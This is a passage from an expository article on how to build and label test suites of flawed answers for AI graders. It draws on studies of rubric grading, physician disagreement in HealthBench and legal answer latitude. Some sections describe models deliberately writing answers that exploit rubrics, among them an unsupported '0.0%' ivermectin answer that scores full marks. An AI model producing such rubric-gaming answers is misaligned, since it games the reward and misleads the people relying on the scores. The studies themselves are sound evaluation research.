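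Some of the remaining 21.5% may be mistakes by o3 or by the model that compared the descriptions. But Recchia and colleagues note that reasonable people can also disagree about whether a misleading but technically true statement is an error. Suppose step 2 of a physics solution states that air resistance on a falling feather will be ignored, and step 5 uses that assumption to calculate the landing speed. One expert might mark step 2 as the error, while another might accept it as a stated assumption and mark step 5, where it produces a false result.

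The feather solution is wrong on either view, so the correct verdict is unambiguous for a grader that only has to accept or reject it. If the grader must also name the faulty step, the developer should accept either step as the answer, or an accurate grader will lose marks for naming the one that isn't in the answer key.

### When clinicians reject the answer key

Adversarial MedQA, another FindTheFlaws dataset, uses mistakes that a model made without being asked to. Recchia and colleagues took 319 multiple-choice medical questions, chosen so that GPT-4's answer matched the official key on only 64 of them. For each question, two clinicians read GPT-4's full explanation without seeing the key, then gave their own answers. One clinician, an international medical resident, answered every question. The other came from a pool of nine, most of whom were British doctors. They could search online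 and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

Neither clinician chose the official answer for 97 of the questions. Recchia and colleagues set these aside as unreliable because they couldn't tell whether the question was too hard, the official answer was wrong, or British practice differed from the American practice the questions assume.

The published agreement rates imply that the two clinicians chose the same answer on about 79 of the 97 questions. Two doctors guessing separately among the four other options would agree far less often. A faulty key could explain this agreement, and faulty keys are more likely here because the questions were chosen from those on which GPT-4 and the key disagreed. A British standard or a tempting wrong option could also explain it. Both clinicians had read GPT-4's argument, which may have persuaded them. The resident disagreed with the key on 153 questions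 and agreed with GPT-4 on at least 137 of them.

For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on this set, matching the key only 20% of the time. The resident's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The clinicians in the pool stayed at about 54% on both measures. The two batches contained different questions, so the warning may not have caused the resident's shift. If it did, telling reviewers in other studies that most of the answers are supposed to be wrong could also raise their agreement with the labels.

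The 222 remaining questions were called "reliable" because at least one of the two clinicians matched the key on each, but the two still disagreed with each other on about 107 of them. When Recchia and colleagues had a further clinician judge the GPT-4 answers to these questions, the new reviewers accepted 56% of those labelled flawed. They identified the same error as the original reviewer only 34.4% of the time, while the best model did so 80.4% of the time. A grader with a low detection rate on this dataset may therefore still do at least as well as a practising doctor.

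### Sentence-by-sentence labels in law and surgery

CELS, a third FindTheFlaws dataset, has a label for disagreement. It contains 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both generated an argument for each of the two possible answers to 113 questions, so half of the arguments support a wrong answer. Specialists then marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously faulty.

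| Subject | Sentences | Correct | Ambiguous | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 119 (44%) | 45 (17%) | 104 (39%) |
| Evidence law | 254 | 104 (41%) | 58 (23%) | 92 (36%) |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,306 (55%) | 479 (20%) | 598 (25%) |

Similar shares of the surgery and legal sentences were classed as ambiguous, but under different rules. Two reviewers read each surgery sentence, and it was ambiguous if they disagreed. Three lawyers read each legal sentence, and it was ambiguous only if exactly one of them objected. If two objected and the third saw nothing wrong, the sentence counted as flawed, though some of these sentences would have been ambiguous under the surgery rule. The legal figures also come from only ten questions.

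Recchia and colleagues exclude the ambiguous sentences when they test models, which reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. They showed three other clinicians 168 surgery sentences on which the first two reviewers had agreed. The majority view of the new group matched 91.1% of the labels, or all but about 15.

Experts also agreed more often that a sentence was flawed than on what was wrong with it. A new lawyer objected to 82% of the legal sentences labelled flawed, but gave the same reason as the earlier reviewers for only 59%. For the three clinicians' joint verdicts, the figures were 90% and 85%, though the surgery sample had only 39 flawed sentences.

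### Legal answers that can go either way

The legal questions in CELS came from a guide to the American bar exam. Each had two options, and the lead reviewers always considered the official answer the better one. Many legal tasks have no such answer. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) surveys how people and models grade these tasks, using German examination law as the main example.

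German law gives exam candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. An examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently, with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points than a strong one. Nagl therefore recommends that rubrics give credit for stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments, but not for a bare result. Other countries regulate grading differently, but the reasoning applies wherever lawyers can reasonably disagree.

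Suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park, and the question is whether someone riding an electric scooter broke the rule. The seed answer is no, because the ban exists to protect walkers from cars, and a scooter is light and slow. An editing model told to reverse the conclusion might write a new argument that anything with a motor is a vehicle and that walkers can't hear a scooter coming. The edited answer may deserve as much credit as the seed answer. If the model instead changes only the final "no" to "yes", the answer contradicts its own reasoning and should lose points.

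Carrying a planted error through an entire legal argument can make the answer acceptable again, whereas a mathematical answer stays wrong even if the error is carried through consistently. Someone building a legal suite should therefore be wary of fluent, thorough edits, which a checking model is likely to approve.

Damaging the argument is safer. Nagl proposes testing a grader on variants of one real answer, and deciding beforehand how each change is allowed to affect the score. Removing a decisive reason must lower the score. In the park example, deleting the sentences about the purpose of the ban and the scooter's speed leaves the conclusion unsupported, which is a fault whichever side the answer takes. A defensible alternative solution must not lose credit, so it can serve as a control with no planted error.

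An invented court ruling needs a more careful label. A search of the case law can show that the ruling doesn't exist, so the claim is false, but Nagl requires only that the score not rise. If the rest of the argument is sound, lawyers could disagree about whether to deduct points, as the clinicians disagreed about the invented registry study. The suite can use the label "must not score higher than the original", which the evidence supports.

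If an error is planted early in a legal answer, later steps may depend on it. German courts forbid examiners from penalising a candidate again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier decision, but examiners can still penalise new mistakes in later steps. If the editing model plants one error and adjusts the rest of the answer to match, a grader that deducts points at every step is too harsh, even though each deduction seems justified.

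A defensible early decision can also make later steps unnecessary. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and question B six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no can earn at most four of the ten points. Marking that answer out of four instead would give full marks for less work. Nagl leaves the choice to the examiner, who needs to set a rule before grading starts.

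Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic legal grader on alternative solutions or on errors that follow from earlier ones, so nobody knows how often such graders penalise them wrongly. BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped to build, gives some reason for concern, because results reached by a different route from the reference solution were among the points on which the model grader and the human graders disagreed most.

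Experts disagree about severity in law too, where German examiners differ over which errors are serious enough on their own to fail a candidate. Nagl also describes a Polish study in which a model graded three model-written court judgments, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37. A developer who plants an error of this kind needs the examiner to say in advance whether it should lower the score by a few points or fail the whole exam.

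## Wrong by the rubric or wrong in fact

In Nagl's Polish example, a model gave at least 85 points to court judgments that the exam committee had failed. Either the model misapplied the committee's criteria, or the criteria left out what made the judgments bad. The scores alone don't show which. When a grader fails to catch an answer in a flawed-answer suite, the result is just as ambiguous unless the suite's builder has decided what makes an answer flawed.

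*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. Suppose a customer bought headphones 40 days ago and asks about returning them. The same shop can illustrate three definitions of a flawed answer.

| Definition | Rubric | Flawed answer | What a miss means |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts a stated criterion | "States the 30-day limit" | Gives a limit of 60 days | The grader misapplied the rubric |
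| It is false whatever the rubric says | Covers only tone and the returns address | Gives a limit of 60 days | The rubric may not cover the error |
| It meets every criterion and is still poor | "States the 30-day limit" and "is polite" | Politely gives the 30-day limit, but never says that 40 days is too late | The rubric is incomplete |

Some edits are hard to classify as wrong by the rubric or wrong in fact. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for stress-testing rubric graders, damages answers by reversing statements, removing parts or adding off-topic text. A reversed statement is usually false, but off-topic text isn't, and it fails a criterion only if the rubric asks for brevity or relevance.

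### Answers that contradict a criterion

The usual way to build such an item is to edit an answer until it fails a chosen criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead left the answers unchanged and had Mistral-7B, a small model, rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The sample was 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. Reversing a criterion should flip the grader's verdict, but the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA.

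This result may overstate how often graders err, because a verdict has to flip only when the new criterion is the strict opposite of the old one. If "recommends ibuprofen" becomes "advises against ibuprofen", an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both, so a grader is right to say "not met" twice. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but if some pairs that weren't strict opposites remained and many answers failed the original criterion, some of the apparent errors come from wrong labels.

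*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to set a new default file permission in Django, a web framework. Four of the submitted patches made the same effective change as the reference solution and changed nothing else. The grader gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24, so it must have misjudged at least one.

A label of this kind is reliable only if the criterion is correct. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini reviewed 453 model-written criteria for 100 healthcare questions and judged 85% of them correct. If the faulty criteria were spread at random, about half of the rubrics would contain at least one. An edit that contradicts a faulty criterion may improve the answer.

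### Answers that are false whatever the rubric says

Farrow and colleagues chose their medical errors without looking at the rubrics, and most of the flawed answers scored the same as the originals. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, also defined errors by their clinical meaning. They generated rubrics from retrieved medical guidance and tested them on pairs of answers that differed in one critical clinical fact. The grader called 78.7% of the pairs a tie without a rubric, 68.6% with a rubric that GPT-4o wrote directly from the question, and 61.8% with Chen and colleagues' rubrics. With their rubrics, it preferred the correct answer in the other 38.2%.

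If ties are misses, the grader caught 38.2% of the errors, but this doesn't show whether the grader or the rubric needs fixing. Let c be the share of planted errors that some criterion covers, and g the share of covered errors that the grader catches. If the grader ignores everything else, the detection rate is c × g. A rate of 38% could come from a rubric that covers every error and a grader that catches 38% of them, or from a rubric that covers 40% and a grader that catches 95%. Chen and colleagues found that their rubrics covered 50.2% of the criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench questions. If they covered planted errors at the same rate, the grader caught about 76% of the errors it could have caught. (The paper also reports a ranking score of 0.977 out of 1 for the same pairs. This is hard to square with so many ties, unless the grader called small leads ties or the calculation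 left ties out.)

Breaking results down by type of error can help separate the two causes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A careless grader would probably have caught a few of the 38, so the scoring rule probably doesn't cover that step. A majority vote of model judges, combined with a rule-based checker, caught 97% of all faults without using the benchmark's reference answers.

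A broad criterion can in principle cover factual errors that a rubric doesn't list individually. One of Chen and colleagues' rubrics deducts five points for "inaccurate or misleading information" about heart disease, so any false claim on the subject violates the rubric, and a grader who misses one has made a mistake. But the criterion doesn't supply the facts, so the grader has to know them.

More specific criteria have drawbacks too. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for failing to seek information, the grader applied it to about 45% of the 500 original answers. Some of those answers may really have needed to ask the patient something, but the criterion did little to distinguish the flawed answers from the originals.

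### Answers that meet every criterion and are still poor

A builder finds these answers by trying to beat the rubric. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers that would score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model, which saw neither the attack strategy nor the score, decided which high-scoring answers were exploits. At first, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria, for example by naming what not to reward, cut this to 36.0%.

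Agreement between graders hardly changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it was a poor guide to how easily an answer could exploit the rubric. The labels depend on how the second model interpreted each criterion's intent, and another reader might interpret it differently.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) use such answers to repair the rubric. In one step, a model writes a deliberately weak answer whose flaws the current rubric may not cover. A reviewer model is given the question and the answer, but not the rubric, and lists concrete defects. Another model call turns any defects that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. In the headphones example, the reviewer might note that the answer doesn't tell the customer whether a return is possible, and the rubric would gain the criterion "says that 40 days is too late".

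In the next step, a model tries to write a good answer that satisfies every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing.

Some of the reviewer's complaints will be matters of taste. To remove misleading criteria, Tkachenko and colleagues compare five answers from a stronger model with three from a weaker one, and have the grader judge each answer three times. The gap is the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's. If the stronger model's answers pass a criterion in 12 of 15 judgements (80%) and the weaker model's pass in all 9 (100%), the gap is −20 points. The pipeline deletes any criterion with a gap below −10 points. A criterion based on taste that both models satisfy equally often has a gap of zero, so the pipeline keeps it unless a separate check finds that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it.

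Answer rankings from the finished rubrics agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% more than the best competing method's rankings did. The new criteria seem useful overall, but this result doesn't confirm that each "weak" answer was really weak.

The label is even looser in *RubricRAG* (2026), where a model generated the "bad" answer from randomly chosen rubrics. Graders often marked both the good and the bad answers as satisfying broad criteria. Those ties may result from vague rubrics, but an answer written for the wrong rubric can still be decent.

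### ImpossibleRubrics and fixed evidence

Each of the 169 main tasks in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, ImpossibleRubrics, supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion that they don't support. A certificate, fixed in advance, lists what an honest answer must and must not say. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents without seeing the certificate. An attacking model then writes an answer to score well on that rubric. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer and a verifying model finds that the attacking answer violates the certificate.

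One task requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet still gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The rubric rewards the flaw, which is worse than not mentioning it.

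Across 150 tasks, Qin and colleagues found that exploitation rates for rubrics from eleven models ranged from 8% (Claude Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics copied from the certificates were never exploited on these tasks, but this result is partly circular because the verifying model used the same certificates.

Qin and colleagues tried three verifying models on the hard tasks and found that the choice of model could more than double the rate. All three flagged the same 15 of the 45 attacking answers, at least two flagged 28, and at least one flagged 36. Even the 15 unanimous verdicts aren't independent, because a mistake in a certificate would affect all three models. An early certificate on vitamin D, for example, wrongly let a confident "no" pass as honest when the evidence was insufficient either way. Three of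 the prepared honest answers were also inconsistent with their own certificates. Qin and colleagues conclude that these problems "leave label correctness unresolved". They did not repeat the 150-task comparison with the other verifying models, so the 8–26% range depends on the original model.

That rate was also measured under deliberate attack. In a smaller test, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the rubric. On 13 tasks at least one answer was honest, and on those tasks the answer with the highest rubric score never violated the certificate. With so few tasks, though, the true failure rate could be as high as 21%.

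### Partial credit for each criterion

An altered answer can fail one criterion and deserve full marks on another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore label each criterion separately. Their questions are about images, and each criterion gets 0 for a wrong or missing element, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 1 for a correct one. For example, if a question asks for a chart's title and the year with the highest sales, an answer with the right title and the wrong year gets 1 for the title and 0 for the year. A test suite that labels the whole answer "wrong" could count the deserved credit for the title as a failure to catch the error.

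For most types of flaw, a single model receives the question, the original answer and the rubric, rewrites the answer with a specified flaw, and then marks its own rewrite as a strict human grader would. Where a criterion has a checkable value, the model records the value given in the answer, and a program compares it with the target. Two other models check that the marks fit the answer and that the flaw is the intended one, and no human marks the answers.

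Yu and colleagues tested their grader on 1,000 altered answers. The grader gave undeserved credit at a rate of 1.5% for irrelevant answers, 5.6% for wrong but plausible ones, 11.5% for those with no final answer and 18.0% for those designed to fool it. Among the plausible answers, the rate was 3.2% for checkable values and 8.7% for criteria that needed judgement. Part of this difference could come from the labels, because a model that marks strictly may give 0.5 where a reasonable grader gives 1.

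Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more receive only partial credit, so losing half a credit on one criterion can eliminate the whole reward. For example, if three essential criteria have equal weight, and we ignore a step that rescales the credits, credits of 1, 0.5 and 1 earn five-sixths of the points, while 0.5, 0.5 and 1 earn nothing.

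Graders find these distinctions difficult. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 graded students' science answers. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and it most often confused "partially correct" with "correct". More labels give more ways to disagree, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

A rubric's weights matter too, because an answer could fail an essential criterion and lose few points if that criterion has little weight. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. But a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, so the finding shows only that a model disagreed with the experts who wrote the rubrics.

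### One altered answer with opposite labels

Suppose the task is to summarise a company's press release, which says that sales rose from 50 million dollars to 56 million, or 12%. The audited accounts, published later, put sales at 54 million, a rise of 8%. The seed summary says 12%, and the edit changes this to 8%.

A newsletter editor who wants faithful summaries might write a rubric that awards four points for "gives the growth figure in the release" and six for clarity and length. The seed answer scores 10 and the altered one scores 6. An investor might instead award the four points for "gives the correct growth figure", which reverses the scores.

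Both rubrics are reasonable, and a perfect grader would lower the score under one and raise it under the other. If the suite labels the altered answer "wrong" without recording which rubric applies, it will count a missed error against the investor's grader. ImpossibleRubrics matches the editor's rubric, since its certificates determine what the supplied documents support. An answer could therefore violate a certificate even if it used a true figure from a later study.

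### Which standard the label should follow

Labelling against the rubric gives the grader a well-defined job. A reviewer can often check the label by reading the criterion and the answer, and a miss is the grader's mistake. But a grader can then get a perfect score and still give harmful rewards. For example, a grader that followed the ivermectin rubric exactly would give full marks for an unsupported claim. Defenders can reply that the rubric is at fault and that developers should test rubrics separately, as Tkachenko and colleagues do. This is a good reply if developers actually run the separate test.

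Labelling answers by the facts, even where the rubric doesn't cover the error, tests the reward that training will use. Roy and colleagues treat one grader with two rubrics as two different evaluators, and a model in training gets its reward from the grader and rubric together. If together they miss an error, it goes unpunished, whichever is at fault. But this standard marks a grader wrong for following its instructions. If the developer responds by training the grader to deduct points for errors outside the rubric, the deductions will depend on the grader's own assessment of the facts, and Farrow and colleagues' grader classified real studies published after 2024 as fabricated. The developer can avoid this by adding a criterion to the rubric instead of retraining the grader.

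Developers can label each item both ways, recording which criteria the answer fails and whether it contains a false claim. If the grader misses an error, the developer should fix the grader if a criterion covers the error and the rubric if none does. A true answer that fails a criterion, such as a correct temperature given in Fahrenheit when the rubric requires another unit, should be used to test whether the grader follows the rubric, but not whether it catches false claims.

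Someone still has to decide whether a criterion covers the error, and models may be unreliable at inspecting rubrics. Aich and colleagues gave 480 rubrics with planted defects and 60 without to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to name the defect or answer "none". It answered "none" for only 18% of the rubrics without planted defects. A developer who asks a model whether the rubric caused a missed error should therefore expect it to find fault with the rubric too often.

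## How far experts disagree when they grade ordinary answers

People also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion even when nobody has planted an error in it. The more often they disagree, the less a developer can trust a label based on one expert's opinion.

HealthBench includes 60,896 judgements made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. The 34 criteria each apply to many conversations and cover matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context.

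Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in these data. The physicians marked the criterion met in 77% of their judgements and split on 22.5% of cases. About 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so a split usually means one vote each way.

### What the split rate implies for a single label

If two physicians each marked "met" at random 77% of the time, they would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The real physicians disagreed less often, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was still a little under 0.4.

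If every case has a right answer and each physician independently gets it wrong equally often, a split rate of 22.5% implies that each is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with one physician's labels on only about 87% of cases. Both physicians would be wrong on fewer than 2% of cases, so a developer who kept only the cases on which two physicians agreed would have far fewer bad labels. This estimate is optimistic, because physicians with similar training may share mistakes, and some cases may have no right answer.

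Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* that physicians' agreement ranged from 67% to 95% across five kinds of clinical case. The lowest figure came from a 19-point rubric, on which two people can easily differ by a point. The rubric's difficulty doesn't fully explain every grader's low agreement, though, because on the same cases Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed only about 30% of the time.

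Raw agreement also rises when reviewers give most items the same label, as Farrow and colleagues' clinicians did with planted errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct. They agreed on 89.1% of answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was slightly lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66.

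### Dividing up the variation

Variance decomposition estimates how much each source contributes to the differences between labels, with "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0. If some physicians marked almost everything met and others almost nothing, most of the variation would come from the physicians. If all physicians agreed, but answers always met some criteria and never met others, the variation would come from the criteria.

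Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model in which each label depends on an overall average, the physician's general leniency, the difficulty of the criterion, and variation that those three don't explain.

| Source | Share of the variation in labels |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Left over, at the level of the individual case | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because most physicians were about equally lenient. A physician one standard deviation harsher than average would mark "met" only about 7 percentage points less often.

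The 81.8% in the last row includes both disagreement and differences between answers that physicians agree about, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, their labels differ even if physicians agree on both. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the figure as disagreement, either because physicians react differently to a particular case or because the same physician might decide differently on another day.

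The rate at which pairs of physicians disagree gives a rough way to separate the two. When labels are 0 or 1, the variation within a case is half that rate. The rate is about 0.22, so the variation within cases is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. General leniency accounts for 2.4 of those 61 percentage points, and disagreement specific to the case accounts for about 58. That leaves about 23 of the 81.8 points for differences between answers that physicians agree about. Disagreement is still the largest part, but well below 81.8%.

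These figures suggest that replacing a harsh reviewer would do little to reduce disputes. Even if every physician had been equally lenient, the split rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

Changing the criterion doesn't reduce disagreement much either. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in labels but only about 4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, or 7% under an alternative model. Across seven groups of criteria, the disagreement rate ranged from 19% for expressing uncertainty appropriately to 30% for seeking context. The clinicians in Farrow and colleagues' study also often disagreed about planted failures to seek information.

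### When the reviewer matters more

HealthBench's physicians answered a narrow yes-or-no question, and broader questions leave more room for personal standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 unedited answers for eight qualities on five-point scales. Although they had trained together on the rubric for 90 minutes, only 9% to 30% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the quality, reflected differences between the answers.

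The psychiatrists disagreed most about "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 and said in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4.

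Replacing the stricter psychiatrist would have changed these labels a lot, but it would only have hidden a disagreement about what the answers should do. Splitting the quality into two criteria would work better, because both psychiatrists could then agree on whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, and the developer could decide whether answers must say so. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common such differences are.

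The HealthBench labels also do not indicate severity. Two physicians may both mark "recommends urgent care" as not met, while one thinks the patient is in danger and the other thinks an appointment next week would be enough.

### Good, bad and middling answers

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed more on those in between. Part of this pattern comes from how quality was scored, which was as the share of physicians' marks that were "met". If every mark is "met", there is no disagreement. Even random marks would produce the pattern. Two physicians marking at random would disagree on 50% of cases if each marked "met" half the time, but on only 18% if each marked "met" 90% of the time.

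To reduce this effect, Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated the quality score without the case whose disagreement they were predicting. The share of disagreement that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. The pattern therefore seems to be partly real, but weaker than it first appeared.

The evidence is also weaker for bad answers than for good ones. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of the marks were "met", but on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were. The second group mixes middling answers with very bad ones, so we can't tell from it how well physicians agree on the very bad answers that a flawed-answer suite is supposed to contain.

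Pathology provides a better test because a separate panel can decide what each slide shows. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 diagnoses by 115 pathologists with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus on 96% of readings for invasive cancer and 87% for harmless tissue, but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

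Atypia seems hard to classify, and not only because it lies in the middle of the scale, where a pathologist can err in either direction. Pathologists gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of the atypia readings, which alone is more than their total error rate on harmless tissue. Cancer confined to the milk ducts also has a category on either side, yet they matched the consensus on it 84% of the time. The consensus is an imperfect standard. The three experts had initially all agreed on only 75% of the slides, and Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' did.

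Radiologists disagree about as often as HealthBench's physicians. *Setting the standard* (Goldmacher, Goldberg et al., 2026) compared local investigators with independent central reviewers across 39 cancer drug trials. The two groups reached different conclusions for 17.7% of patients about whether the cancer had progressed, and for 12.2% about whether it had responded to treatment.

Disagreement about response was lowest for the liver cancer in the study, at 5.4%, and highest for cervical cancer, at 20.0%. According to the central reviewers, 15% of liver patients and 62% of cervical patients had responded. Two sets of random labels at those rates would disagree on about 26% and 47% of patients, so the difference in response rates explains only part of the gap. Goldmacher and colleagues point out that two competent readers can disagree without either being wrong, for example when a tumour's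 change in size is close to the threshold.

### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, so more information could remove it. For example, a parent might ask how much medicine to give a child without stating the child's age or weight. Irreducible uncertainty remains even when the question is complete, because medicine has no settled answer.

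| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the number of split cases divided by the number of agreed ones. They are 0.39 for questions with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 for those with none, which gives the ratio of 2.55. Irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and then easily check whether an answer includes that caveat.

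The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, an effect Borgohain and Mariathas call modest. It could still matter in practice. If extra information lowered the split rate for the 3,420 cases to 13.2%, the rate across all tagged cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of the splits.

That is probably too hopeful, because nobody added the missing facts and asked the physicians again. Graders may also judge answers to incomplete questions on more contestable criteria, such as whether the answer should have asked for more context. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians who independently labelled 50 answers reached a kappa of only 0.47, but that figure comes only from incomplete cases, and they might have disagreed about complete cases too.

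Adding context is still an easy precaution for a suite builder, as it was with the blood-pressure target. If a planted error doubles a child's dose of syrup, the question should give the child's age and weight and the syrup's strength, so that every reviewer checks the same dose. Leaving these facts out makes sense only if the suite is testing whether an answer includes a request for them.

### Finding the disputed items

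A developer would save money by predicting which items experts will dispute and sending only those to several reviewers. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this with little success. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen disputed item than to a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Simple features, such as answer length and the wording of the criterion, scored 0.58. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.485.

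Medical specialty predicted disagreement no better. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a clear difference in how often physicians split. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own field, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. They didn't test whether a strong language model could predict a dispute from reading the case, which might work better than general-purpose embeddings.

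Making model graders agree with one another doesn't resolve disagreements among people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five model graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another but didn't agree any more with human experts. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement detectably improved. Han and Kim excluded cases on which the physicians had tied, so their result doesn't show how the rewriting affected the most disputed cases.

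Reviewers have some idea of when others will disagree. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study matched the consensus on 81% of the readings they considered easier and 62% of those they considered harder. A suite builder could therefore ask reviewers to rate each item's difficulty and send the harder items to more people. But this would miss many disputes, because the pathologists disagreed with the consensus on almost a fifth of the easier readings.

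The builder therefore needs several reviewers for at least a random sample of the items. Two reviewers often agree by luck on an item that divides the profession. If reviewers vote independently, the chance of seeing a split is:

| Experts who would accept the answer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 41% |

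HealthBench's 22.5% therefore probably understates how many cases would divide a larger group. But some of the splits may be mistakes by reviewers. If two reviewers each independently misread 5% of clear items, they will split on almost 10% of them.

The HealthBench data can't separate slips from lasting differences of opinion, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read slides of atypia repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A suite builder can check how consistent reviewers are by giving them some of the same items again, weeks later and in a different order. If reviewers often change their verdicts, disagreement between them on those items is weak evidence of a real difference of opinion.

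## What audits of released benchmarks have found

The labels of a released benchmark rarely change, and other researchers copy them into new benchmarks, mistakes included. A few teams have rechecked the labels in published test sets for graders and fact-checkers. Reading every item takes too long, so they mostly used models to select items for people to read, and that selection affected which errors they could find.

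### Choosing 344 items from 1,749

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited tests for fact-checkers, which are models that read a document and a statement and decide whether the document supports the statement. The unsupported statements do the same job as the answers in a flawed-answer suite. Seo and colleagues drew on 14 benchmarks and used a model to remove statements too vague to check, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." That left 1,749 items, about half labelled supported and half unsupported. They then narrowed these down in two steps:

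1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item. An item stayed in if at least one model disagreed with its label, which was true of about 40%.
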